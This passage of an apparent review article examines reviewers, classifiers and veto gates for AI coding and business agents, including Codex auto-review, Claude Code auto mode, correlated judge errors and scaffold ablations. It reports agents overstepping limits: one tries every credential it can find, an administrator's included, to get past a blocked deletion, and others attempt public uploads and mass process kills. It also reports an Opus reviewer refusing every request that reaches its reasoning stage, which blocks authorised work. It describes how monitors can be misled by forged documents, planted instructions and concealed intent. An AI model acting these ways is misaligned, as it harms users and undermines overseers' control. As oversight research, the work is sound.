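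Three checks run at the same time before each tool-using step. They look for invalid or missing arguments, for a required tool the agent skipped, and for redundant or irrelevant calls. If a step fails a check, the agent gets feedback and can retry up to twice. If the problem remains, the software blocks the call and alerts a person. Naik and colleagues call the checks "rule-based", but Claude Sonnet 4.5 performs all three. A step that passes therefore takes four model calls, including the agent's own, and one that uses both retries takes 12.

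With Claude Opus 4.5 as the agent, the checks turned 30 of its 151 failures into passes and 2 of its 429 passes into failures, raising the pass rate by 4.8 percentage points. These changes are too one-sided to be mostly random variation between runs. If the same rates applied to other agents, the checks would help any agent that fails more than about 2.3% of scenarios.

Naik and colleagues describe 2 in 429 as a false-positive rate of 0.5%. In the formula, this is f·b, the share of successes that the checks turned into failures. The checks may have wrongly rejected many more calls that the agent then got through on a retry.

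The checks raised the scores of all six models tested by 2.8 to 7.7 points. Safety instructions in the system prompt changed scores by −0.3 to +5.5 points. DeepSeek-V3.2 gained the most from both, 7.7 points with the checks and 5.5 with the instructions alone, while Opus 4.5 gained only 0.4 from the instructions. The prompt didn't contain the same guidance as the checks, so these results don't show whether the same rules work better as instructions or as checks.

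A more serious problem is that Sonnet 4.5 also wrote the scenarios and graded the results, so its feedback may have steered agents towards what it would grade highly. Human reviewers approved every scenario and agreed with 56 of 60 sampled grades, so this bias is less likely to explain the whole gain.

These checks may have done better than the critic in *The Intervention Paradox* because they identify a specific fault in a specific call, whereas the critic predicts that the whole run will fail. But detailed feedback isn't always safer. When Vasudev and colleagues replaced a generic warning with an explanation written for the situation, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%.

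### A manager with the same blind spots

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an agent called Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's offices and lost money, partly by giving customers discounts and free items. In the second phase, Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs added a manager agent called Seymour Cash. It set targets, and financial decisions required its approval.

Discounts fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved. The manager refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently, but it approved about eight times as many. It also tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits, both of which give up the whole price of an item. Anthropic noted that the manager and Claudius ran on the same model and shared many weaknesses.

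The approval figures don't give a false-negative rate, because nobody reports how many of the requests should have been refused. Better prompts also helped reduce discounts, so the manager doesn't account for the whole fall. The shop started to make money, but Anthropic suggests that this may have happened in spite of the manager. Requiring Claudius to check prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them seems to have helped more.

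The shared weakness showed when an employee proposed a contract to buy a large quantity of onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Both agents were ready to go ahead until another employee told them that a 1958 US law bans onion futures.

The manager was also vulnerable to false information that came through Claudius. According to To Vima, when the *Wall Street Journal* tested the shop, someone showed Claudius forged board documents suspending the manager's approval power. Claudius relayed the message to the manager, which accepted it. Auto mode's classifier reduces this risk by not reading the agent's explanations or tool results.

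### How much two reviewers miss together

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of unacceptable actions and either one can veto. An unacceptable action gets through only if both miss it. That happens 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2) if their errors are independent, but 20% of the time, the same as with one reviewer, if they miss exactly the same actions.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the general formula. If the reviewers' miss rates are *m₁* and *m₂* and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share that both miss is

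m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

If each reviewer misses 20% of unacceptable actions, both miss 4% plus 16% times ρ. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 model judges to check product data, measured an average correlation of 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. With those correlations, two reviewers from the same family would both miss 12.5% of unacceptable actions, and two from different families would both miss 9.4%. Using different families helps, but 9.4% is still more than twice the 4% expected if the reviewers' errors were independent.

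Adding more reviewers soon stops helping. If *k* judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured a correlation of 0.39 among nine models from seven families, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent votes. However many such judges a developer added, the total could never exceed 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 questions, although independent judges would have been unanimously wrong on fewer than one.

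Kohli's judges decided whether one sentence follows from another, and an answer counted as wrong if it disagreed with the majority of 100 people. Some of the shared errors may therefore be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences. A simulation that accounted for each question's difficulty explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall.

The problem may grow as models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between accurate models, and between models that shared a developer or base architecture.

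Choosing a reviewer from another model family may also matter less than choosing an accurate one. Gorbett and colleagues trained simple classifiers to detect from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. A pair with less correlated errors can still accept more false statements if its members are individually less accurate.

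A further problem with self-review is that models rate an action as safer when it appears in the conversation as their own earlier turn (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Attribution Bias*). In one test, this made a model five times as likely to approve code that followed an attacker's planted instructions. Telling the model that it had written the code made little difference, and more reasoning did not consistently help. The bias was much weaker when the action appeared as the user's text in a new conversation, so a developer can reduce it without changing models. The weaker bias may explain why self-review in Tanveer's test, where the reviewer judged the solution separately, was too harsh on right answers instead of too lenient.

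*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared pairs of reviews on 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6, which contained 150 planted errors in total. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors, and one of those reviews plus one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair did not do significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the improvement may come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Song could not verify the original outputs of the same-model reviews. The weakest outside reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, scored no higher on its own than the model that had written the work.

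## What vetoes stop in deployed coding agents

Most of the experiments above tested reviewers on a few hundred decisions in tasks that researchers wrote. OpenAI and Anthropic run reviewers on programmers' everyday work, and both have published how often those reviewers block an action. How much harm the blocks prevented is much harder to judge from these figures.

### Which actions reach the Codex reviewer

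OpenAI's Codex normally works in a sandbox, where it can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands, but can't use the network. Anything else needs approval. Until April 2026, users could either give that approval themselves or choose Full Access mode, which removes the limits. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a third option, in which a separate Codex agent approves or denies each request.

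According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer handles commands that need wider permissions, network requests the sandbox has blocked, edits outside the chosen folder and visits to new websites. Actions the sandbox already allows run without review, and requests to control desktop applications still go to the user.

The reviewer reads a shortened record of the session that includes the user's messages, the agent's tool calls and their results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. Claude Code's classifier, by contrast, does not see tool results. The reviewer is meant to block serious or hard-to-reverse harm, such as leaking secrets or deleting data, but it may approve a risky action that the user explicitly asked for.

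### Seven vetoes in 10,000 actions

Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the reviewer's effect with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The other 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713 and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The reviewer therefore vetoed 0.07% of all actions and about 1% of those it reviewed. The user was interrupted 3 times instead of 720, which fits OpenAI's statement that sessions stop for approval about 200 times less often. These ratios depend on the sandbox as well as the reviewer, because a looser sandbox would send fewer actions to review.

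Vetoes this rare can still be worthwhile if they prevent severe harm. Suppose each review takes 5 seconds, each mistaken veto wastes 5 minutes, and all seven vetoes are mistaken. The reviewer then adds about 1.6 hours per 10,000 actions. At that rate, preventing one accident that would destroy 40 hours of work offsets the time added over about 250,000 actions. The reviewer would therefore save as much time as it adds if about one veto in 180 prevented such an accident.

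OpenAI has not published how many of the reviewer's real denials were correct, so outsiders cannot tell whether it meets that standard. The reviewer approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests from March 2026 that users had approved. Its false-positive rate was 0.9% if all of those requests were acceptable, but some of the denials may have caught dangerous requests that users had approved without reading.

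Real traffic contains too few dangerous actions to measure how many the reviewer misses, so Trębacz and colleagues tested it on synthetic cases. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security settings and irreversible operations. It denied 99.3% of synthetic prompt-injection cases in three categories. That rate fell to 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though Trębacz and colleagues judge that most of the additional misses were not serious.

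They also warn against treating the reviewer as a guarantee of security. In their own tests, people and automated systems sometimes misled it into approving commands the user had not authorised. It also offers little protection against a model that deliberately hides its intentions, which could write a harmless-looking request or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer does not check actions.

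### After a denial

When the Codex reviewer denies a request, the software gives the agent the reason and tells it not to work around the denial to get the same result. The agent may continue only if it finds a "materially safer" alternative. Otherwise, it must stop and ask the user. Trębacz and colleagues report that the agent finds an acceptable solution in more than half of cases, which is consistent with the four out of seven in the snapshot.

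OpenAI's software ends the agent's turn after three denials in a row, or after ten among the last 50 reviews in that turn. If 1% of reviews ended in denial at random, three in a row would occur about once in a million reviews, so the limit mainly stops an agent that keeps pursuing a blocked goal.

Claude Code's limit of 20 blocks applies to the whole session, so a long session could reach it through scattered mistakes. The ten-in-50 rule takes effect only when the reviewer has denied a fifth of recent requests.

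An agent can keep trying to get around a veto. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) reports a test of four coding agents in which one tried to clear a lock with a forbidden deletion command. A fixed gate blocked it seven times while it tried every credential it could find, including an administrator's. The agent then told the user what it had done. The gate held, but searching for other credentials was not a much safer way to proceed.

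The products differ in whether a user can overrule a veto. In Codex, the user can authorise one retry of a denied action, but the retry goes back to the reviewer, which may deny it again. Anthropic has a category of "hard denies", such as sending a company's code or secrets to an outside destination, which the classifier should never approve. A user who wants such an action must leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Developers can write fixed deny rules, which Anthropic applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

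### Vetoes in everyday use of Claude Code

Anthropic describes three actions that auto mode stopped inside the company. When an upload to an internal drive failed, an agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. In another case, the agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 pods (groups of running programs) and had queued deletions that would have ended training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. In the third, a user asked for read-only access to billing data, but the agent chose a role with full administrative control. Each time, the agent then found a safer method or asked the user.

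These cases show that vetoes can stop serious mistakes by agents that nobody is attacking. But there are only three, and the developer picked them, so they can't show how often this happens or whether a person would have stopped the same commands.

*Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that about 10% of session transcripts at Gusto, a business software company, contained a denial. This is compatible with the much smaller figure for Codex, because a session contains many actions. If each action had a 0.07% chance of a veto, a session of 150 actions would have a 10% chance of at least one.

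Mistaken blocks alone could produce the 10% that Vorwerck calls evidence that the classifier is "doing real work". At the 0.4% false-positive rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 harmless reviewed actions would have a 10% chance of at least one denial.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

To compare auto mode with human approval, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company. The testers knew they were in a study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, the researchers changed the text of one permission prompt to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if the tester approved it. The researchers then checked whether auto mode would have blocked the same command.

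The testers blocked 143 of the commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89.0%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other cells in the table can be calculated from these figures.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
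| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If either the classifier or the testers could veto a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers caught 15% of the commands the classifier caught and 5% of those it missed.

People also became less attentive as a session went on, blocking about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This supports asking people about fewer actions, so that they give each remaining question more attention. In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents, though plans may simply contain more to disagree with.

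The experiment is good evidence that the classifier recognises planted, obviously dangerous commands far more often than people clicking through prompts do. But the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than someone whose company's database was at risk. Obvious danger is also easier for the classifier to recognise than cases where it is unclear what the user authorised, which made up most of its known misses in March.

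Anthropic also gives no false-positive rate for this experiment. It measured a low rate on real traffic in March, which makes indiscriminate blocking unlikely, but it was testing an earlier version.

### Sessions with manual approval and with auto mode

Anthropic also looked for harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. It started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that allowed the use of their data. A model rated each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm that the user had not explicitly requested and that rated 7 or more out of 10 occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. That level of severity is comparable to deleting rows from a production database.

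The gap held at every severity level that Anthropic tested. It reflects harm that agents actually did, which the testers' experiment could not measure. But auto mode was not yet the default, so users who chose it may have given their agents different tasks from users who did not.

Users may choose manual approval for their riskier work. A cloud engineer at Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when an agent works on production infrastructure, and Anthropic recommends the same for high-stakes changes. If many users do this, manual sessions will contain more opportunities for serious harm, even if people review those commands well. Session length could instead make manual approval look better, since Claude works nine times as long between interruptions in auto mode as it did under the previous default, and a longer session has more chances to go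 wrong.

Another problem is that the comparison uses only flagged sessions, so the result could reverse if the safety systems flag a larger share of auto mode sessions than manual ones. If they flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, Anthropic's rates would imply serious unrequested harm in 6.3 manual sessions and 7.2 auto mode sessions per 10,000. Anthropic publishes neither the flagging rates nor the number of sessions, so readers can't rule this out or calculate a margin of error.

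Later comparisons of this kind may be even harder to interpret. Interactive sessions have started in auto mode on every plan since version 2.1.283, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). As a result, the people who still approve actions manually will increasingly be those with a reason to.

Neither study compares the same agent on the same tasks with and without a veto. An injection test that Anthropic commissioned comes closer, but it covers only attacks by outsiders. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* offers a small comparison on ordinary work. Its gate denied requests in 5 of 90 steps, while agents with a neutral instruction file and no gate crossed a boundary in 4 of 60 runs. These results suggest that agents seldom try to cross a boundary and that a gate matters when they do. The counts are too small to measure the benefit, and the study's pre-planned analysis was inconclusive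 on every question.

### When the user hasn't stated the limits

Independent tests published later in 2026 found much worse results for the deployed reviewers. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs, restarting services and cleaning up branches. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) had written these tasks for *Measuring the Permission Gate* to stress-test auto mode, and they deliberately left the limits of the user's permission unclear in the requests.

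The reviewers approved most of the out-of-scope actions their agents proposed: 13 of 24 for Claude Code, 78 of 84 for Codex and 28 of 35 for Qwen Code. They were not significantly more likely to block an out-of-scope action than an authorised one.

These rates are high mainly because the reviewers did not have the rules they were supposed to apply. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files for a range of tickets. The answer key allows the agent to delete only the user's own files, but the user never mentions ownership. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke only rules that appeared in neither the request nor the tools' output.

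Yang and colleagues then added a sentence stating the limits to each request and replayed the same recorded actions.

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With limits stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20% to 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

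One sentence greatly reduced misses and also reduced false alarms, although the drop in Codex's false alarms could be due to chance. Small samples make the exact rates uncertain. Claude Code's reviewer missed 13, 10 and 16 of the same 24 actions in three passes with the original requests.

The agents improved even more than the reviewers. When they repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated in the request, none of the three proposed an out-of-scope action, so the reviewers had none to veto. The share of tasks that ended in the correct state rose from 25% to 94% for Claude Code, from 34% to 99% for Codex and from 21% to 49% for Qwen Code.

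*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that removing the sentence stating what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1% in the benchmark from *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026).

Stronger reviewer models did not solve the problem. Replacing Codex's reviewer with a more capable OpenAI model raised its misses from 77 to 82 of 84. In Claude Code, switching the reviewer to Claude Opus 5.5 cut misses from 10 to 1 of 24, but Opus refused every request that reached the reasoning stage, and the software counts a refusal as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, the switch raised mistaken blocks from 23 to 134.

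More information about the targets helped only when the limits were stated, because a reviewer who knows who owns a file also needs to know whether ownership matters. When nine models took the same test without stated limits, adding the tools' output and details such as an object's owner changed the miss rate from 58% to 59%. With the limits stated, the same information cut it from 9% to 1%.

Some of Codex's remaining misses occur because its reviewer considers risk as well as authorisation. In one run with the limits stated, the reviewer correctly rated 76 of the 84 actions as having little authorisation. Of these, it blocked all 46 it rated high-risk but approved 16 of the 30 it rated medium-risk, usually because the damage was small or reversible. Yang and colleagues count these approvals as errors, although a reviewer meant to stop serious harm might reasonably allow some of them.

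This also helps explain the gap between these results and OpenAI's 90.3% recall, since OpenAI tested more serious actions. Neither figure estimates the miss rate in everyday work. The ambiguous tasks came from a single benchmark. The added sentences came from its answer key, so they were more complete than most users' instructions.

### Google's plain-language rules

Google's semantic governance policies let an organisation write such limits down once. Google released them in preview on 20 November 2026, according to *Google Adds a Safety Check That Reads Every AI Agent Action* (Faisal, 2026). They apply to business agents in general, not only coding agents. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* traces the design to research by Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai.

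In the check that Google Cloud's *Overview* describes, a gateway intercepts the model's response before it reaches the agent and sends any proposed tool call to a language model that acts as judge. The judge checks whether the call matches the user's request and follows the organisation's rules, such as a ban on automatic refunds above $75. If the call fails either test, the gateway replaces it with a denial message, which can include the reason so that the agent can explain the block to the user.

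*Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (Pogorelec, 2026) retells an example in which a finance team allows unreleased results to go only to company addresses. The judge lets the agent email them to the company's controller but blocks an email to an outside investor, even though the user asked for it. It also stops the agent from deleting drafts when the instruction came from a document rather than from the user.

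Google warns that verdicts may vary because a language model produces them. Its engineers advise developers to put any fact a rule depends on, such as the date of the earnings release, in the agent's instructions. The judge doesn't evaluate streamed responses, which arrive piece by piece, so agents under these policies must call their models without streaming.

Google Cloud's *Configure semantic governance policies* describes a dry run mode, in which the judge evaluates every call and logs its verdict but blocks nothing. An operator can use it to find mistaken vetoes before they disrupt work. An operator could also randomly assign similar test sessions to dry run or enforcement and compare the results, which would supply the comparison missing from Anthropic's studies. The logs also include the number of tokens used for each verdict. In Google's sample entry, checking a refund took 1,859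 tokens, of which 43 were the judge's output.

Google has not yet published error rates for the judge. It plans to test the system on AgentDojo, according to Faisal.

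## How much of an outcome is due to the model and how much to the architecture

An operator who wants a better agent can add stages to the scaffold or switch to a better base model. Several researchers have measured how much of the variation in agents' scores comes from each. The model usually accounts for most of it, but this doesn't show whether a particular stage is worth adding.

### Dividing up the variation in scores

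Suppose two models attempt the same tasks, once with a plain scaffold and once with a scaffold that includes a reviewer.

| | Plain scaffold | With reviewer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 40% | 52% | 46% |
| Stronger model | 76% | 72% | 74% |
| Average | 58% | 62% | 60% |

The variance is the average squared distance of the four scores from the overall average of 60:

(20² + 8² + 16² + 12²) / 4 = 216.

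A variance decomposition splits the total variance into parts. The two models' averages are each 14 points from the overall average of 60, so the model contributes 14² = 196. The scaffolds' averages are each 2 points from the overall average, so the scaffold contributes 2² = 4.

If the two effects simply added up, the weaker model with the plain scaffold would score 60 − 14 − 2 = 44. It scores 40, and each of the other scores is also 4 points from its predicted value. This 4-point difference is the interaction, which contributes 4² = 16 to the variance. The model therefore accounts for 91% of the variance, the scaffold for 2% and the interaction for 7%.

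The reviewer raises the weaker model's score by 12 points and lowers the stronger model's by 4. The scaffold's share is small partly because these opposite effects mostly cancel out in the averages.

### Coding agents on public leaderboards

Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, decomposed the results of 166 public runs on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real programming problems. Each run pairs a model with a scaffold. His statistical model predicts the log-odds of solving a task, which is the logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure:

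log-odds = μ + γ + δ − b.

Here the agent's ability is μ + γ + δ, where μ is the base model's contribution, γ is the scaffold's, and δ is an adjustment for the particular pairing. The difficulty of the task is *b*. Bulut also analysed 143 runs on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

| Runs | Model | Scaffold | Pairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 | 53% | 38% | 9% |
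| SWE-bench Verified, 35 well-connected runs | 81% | 14% | 5% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The scaffold's 38% share in the full SWE-bench sample is unreliable because most teams tested only one combination of model and scaffold. Of the 111 models, 93 appear in a single scaffold, and 39 of the 65 scaffolds appear with a single model. When a model and a scaffold appear only together, we can't tell from their score how much each contributed, so the split depends mostly on the statistical method's assumptions about how much models and scaffolds vary in general.

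To avoid this problem, Bulut repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one scaffold or whose scaffold appeared with only one model, until none remained. That left only 10 models and 10 scaffolds. The 95% interval for the scaffold's share runs from 2% to 39%, and the differences between scaffolds are not statistically significant (p = 0.11). On Terminal-Bench the interval is much narrower, from 4% to 14%, and the differences between scaffolds are clearly real.

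Knowing the scaffold also did little to help predict a new pairing's score. On SWE-bench, predictions based on both the model and the scaffold were off by an average of 7.4 points, while predictions using only the average of the same model's other runs were off by 7.2. On Terminal-Bench, the errors were 4.1 and 4.9 points, respectively.

The pairing of model and scaffold can still matter in individual cases. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, in a scaffold from the software company EPAM, but GPT-4o solved only 26% of tasks in that scaffold, compared with 38% to 39% in two others. Some of the share attributed to the pairing comes from ordinary variation between runs, or from differences that the leaderboard doesn't record, such as the scaffold's version. Bulut also warns that none of these effects is causal, because teams choose their models and scaffolds together.

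### Scientific agents

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) attribute an even smaller share of the outcome to the scaffold. They ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b more than 25,000 times on tasks such as simulating materials and identifying unknown ions in a solution, across eight scientific fields. They measured each model's knowledge and reasoning with separate questions, then used those measurements to predict which runs would succeed.

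Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variance that the statistical model explained, the field and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. The choice of language models probably raised the share for reasoning, because GPT-4o dates from 2024 and was much weaker than Sonnet 4.5 in several fields.

The 1.5% figure compares only two scaffolds. In one, called ReAct, the model writes its reasoning and tool calls as a single text. The other uses the structured tool calls that model providers offer. The result shows that the format of tool calls made little difference. Neither scaffold has a reviewer, so the comparison provides no evidence about critics or vetoes.

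Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that better scaffolds alone cannot fix the agents' poor scientific habits. For example, agents ignored evidence they had collected in 68% of the runs examined. The strongest evidence for the conclusion comes from an experiment in which the researchers copied steps from an earlier successful run into the agent's history. One or two good steps raised the success rate in routine work, such as training a program to predict the properties of materials, but in work that required testing hypotheses, agents improved only when they received almost the whole solution.

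This suggests that a good start helps an agent little when it must interpret evidence for itself. However, the experiment did not include the kind of feedback a reviewer could give, such as pointing out that the agent had ignored a test result.

### Why a small share can hide a large effect

How much of the variance a stage accounts for depends on what else varies in the sample. Suppose a reviewer adds 10 points to any model's score. It accounts for 2.7% of the variance if two models score 20% and 80% without it, but 96% if they score 50% and 52%. A stage that every scaffold in the sample already includes would account for none of the variance, however useful it was.

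In Bulut's estimates, even a modest share can represent a large difference. In the well-connected SWE-bench runs, the scaffold's 14% share corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.92 in log-odds. If an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task with an average scaffold, a scaffold one standard deviation better would raise that chance to 72%. On Terminal-Bench, where the scaffold's share is 8%, the same improvement would raise it from 50% to 62%. These differences reflect the whole scaffold, including tools and retries, so they do not measure the value of review.

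An operator who has already chosen a model needs to know how much a stage changes that model's results. An ablation measures this by removing one stage and leaving the rest of the pipeline unchanged.

### Removing one stage at a time

In *Cost-Effective Agent Harnesses for Abstract Reasoning and Generalization on ARC-AGI-1*, Moghe and Chin (2026) ran ablations on 400 visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the agent must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. They used DeepSeek V3.2 as the base model, with its built-in reasoning switched off.

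In their pipeline, five copies of the model look for patterns, and another five each write a program that applies the suspected rule. The software runs the programs on the example grids and submits the two best distinct answers. The copies that write programs have a "think" tool, a private scratchpad for reasoning between actions. They can also revise a program once if it gets at least half, but not all, of the examples right.

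| Version | Puzzles solved | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| One direct answer | 15.5% | $0.002 |
| One answer after written reasoning | 30.0% | $0.004 |
| Full pipeline | 57.5% | $0.25 |
| Pipeline without the think tool | 51.75% | $0.17 |
| Pipeline without revision | 56.75% | At most $0.25 |
| Pipeline that can restart its exploration | 67.25% | $0.62 |

Removing the think tool lowered the score by 5.75 points (95% interval 2.5 to 9.0) and cut the cost by 32%. Moghe and Chin acknowledge that they can't tell whether the model benefited from the private scratchpad itself or just from writing more tokens.

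Removing revision lowered the score by only 0.75 points, which could be due to chance. Revision may have added little because the software could already choose among five programs.

The version that can restart its exploration did much better than ordinary revision. If a program keeps failing on the examples, the agent can ask new copies of the model to look for different patterns and tell them which ideas have already failed. This raised the score by 9.75 points. An agent that had requested new exploration wrote a winning program for 31 of the 45 puzzles that this version solved and the ordinary pipeline did not. This suggests that after a rejection, an agent may do better to reconsider its whole approach than to patch its first attempt.

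The complete system raised the score from 15.5% to 67.25%, at about 310 times the cost of one direct answer. Part of the gain comes from submitting two answers instead of one, though the full pipeline still solved 54.75% with a single submission. Moghe and Chin did not compare the system with hundreds of direct answers on the same budget, and debate's gains often disappeared in comparisons of that kind. Their pipeline could also test each program exactly on the examples, which is possible for few everyday decisions.

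They repeated the main comparison on 99 puzzles with a second model, Qwen3-235B.

| Model | Direct answer | Written reasoning | Pipeline | Pipeline with restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 15.2% | 32.3% | 59.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 17.2% | 28.3% | 48.5% | 54.5% |

The scaffold accounts for 94% of the variance in these eight scores, and the model and its interaction with the scaffold account for 3% each. This is almost the reverse of Bulut's result. The two models have similar abilities, while the scaffolds range from a single call to a team of agents. Neither set of percentages measures how much models or scaffolds matter in general.

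### Three scaffolds and five models

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested every combination of three scaffolds and five models on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning over several steps. Each combination had three attempts at each question.

The baseline scaffold was ReAct. In the second, the model writes a plan and then carries it out from a fresh prompt. The third has a planner, an actor that uses the tools, and a rater that reviews progress and either asks for changes or accepts the result. Of these roles, the rater is closest to a reviewer.

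The table shows the share of correct answers on the harder of the two levels tested. It excludes attempts that failed because of a software fault affecting Anthropic's models. The last column uses unrounded scores.

| Model | ReAct | Planner and executor | Planner, actor and rater | Gain from the rater version over the executor version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | 24.5% | 50.7% | +26.2 |
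| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | 71.0% | 74.4% | +3.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | 82.4% | 83.7% | +1.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | 86.0% | 75.2% | −10.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | 82.2% | 77.9% | −4.3 |

The largest gap for a single model is 28 points, between Opus with ReAct and Opus with the rater. If the excluded attempts count as wrong answers, the gap falls to 14 points. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of structure, because ReAct had different tools. It had a web browser instead of the other scaffolds' search tool, and it lacked their text editor.

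The other two scaffolds had identical tools, so the last column is a fairer test of structure. The rater version was far better for Haiku and clearly worse for Gemini. The differences for the other three models could be due to chance. The comparison still doesn't isolate the rater's effect, because the rater scaffold also breaks the task into parts. All the models ran with their built-in reasoning switched off, which may have made separate planning more useful.

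The structured scaffolds scored higher than ReAct while writing less and making fewer tool calls. On these questions, ReAct averaged 4,800 output tokens and 22 tool calls per attempt, compared with 3,100 tokens and 8.8 calls for the rater version and 2,900 tokens and 6.4 calls for the executor version.

Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on their scaffold. Among the Claude models, this was true on the easier questions, where the gap between the best and worst scaffold shrank from 25 points for Haiku to 3 for Opus. On the harder questions, however, Opus had the largest gap. A strong model may gain little from a better scaffold on easy tasks simply because it already solves most of them.

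The model accounts for about three quarters of the variance in the table's fifteen scores, and the scaffold and the model-scaffold interaction account for about an eighth each. Changing the scaffold could still double Haiku's score, which is not obvious from these shares.

### Stages that help one model and harm another

Stages can have opposite effects even on two models with similar scores. In *Scaffolding the Strategist*, Singh (2026) asked GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini eight questions about Hotelling's model of competition, in which rival firms choose where to locate and what to charge. Of the two, only GPT-5-mini reasons before it answers. GPT-5.2 graded 720 answers from 0 to 10.

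Singh added reasoning stages as instructions in the prompt, not as separate model calls. The table shows how each changed the average grade.

| Added instruction | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| State an analytical framework and commit to it | +0.21 | −0.63 |
| Find and resolve contradictions | −0.27 | −0.76 |
| State principles, make predictions, then decide | −0.40 | +0.31 |
| Argue against the conclusion, then defend or revise it | −0.57 | −1.47 |

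Without added instructions, the models scored 6.25 and 6.55, a difference of 0.30. Six of the eight effects in the table are larger than that. The reversal between committing to a framework and separating principles from decisions is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.002).

Singh proposes that a stage helps when it supplies something the model lacks and interferes when it duplicates what the model already does. This is plausible, but a test of two models from one company isn't enough to establish it. The models differ in more than whether they reason before answering, and the questions cover only one economic theory.

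Telling the models to argue against their own conclusions, the instruction closest to a self-critique stage, lowered both models' grades the most, although the fall for GPT-4.1-mini could be due to chance. Grades tended to fall more on questions the models normally answered well. The net-effect formula for reviewers predicts this, because an agent that is usually right has more correct answers to lose. Part of the pattern may be an artefact of the grading scale, because a grade near 10 has little room to rise.

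Singh also reports that separating principles from decisions closed GPT-5-mini's gap between knowing the right strategy and carrying it out. On the three questions that measured this, correctly executed answers rose from 5 to 7 out of 27, but answers that identified the right principle fell from 10 to 7. Much of the gap therefore closed because the model's stated knowledge got worse.

### Ethical conduct in a survival game

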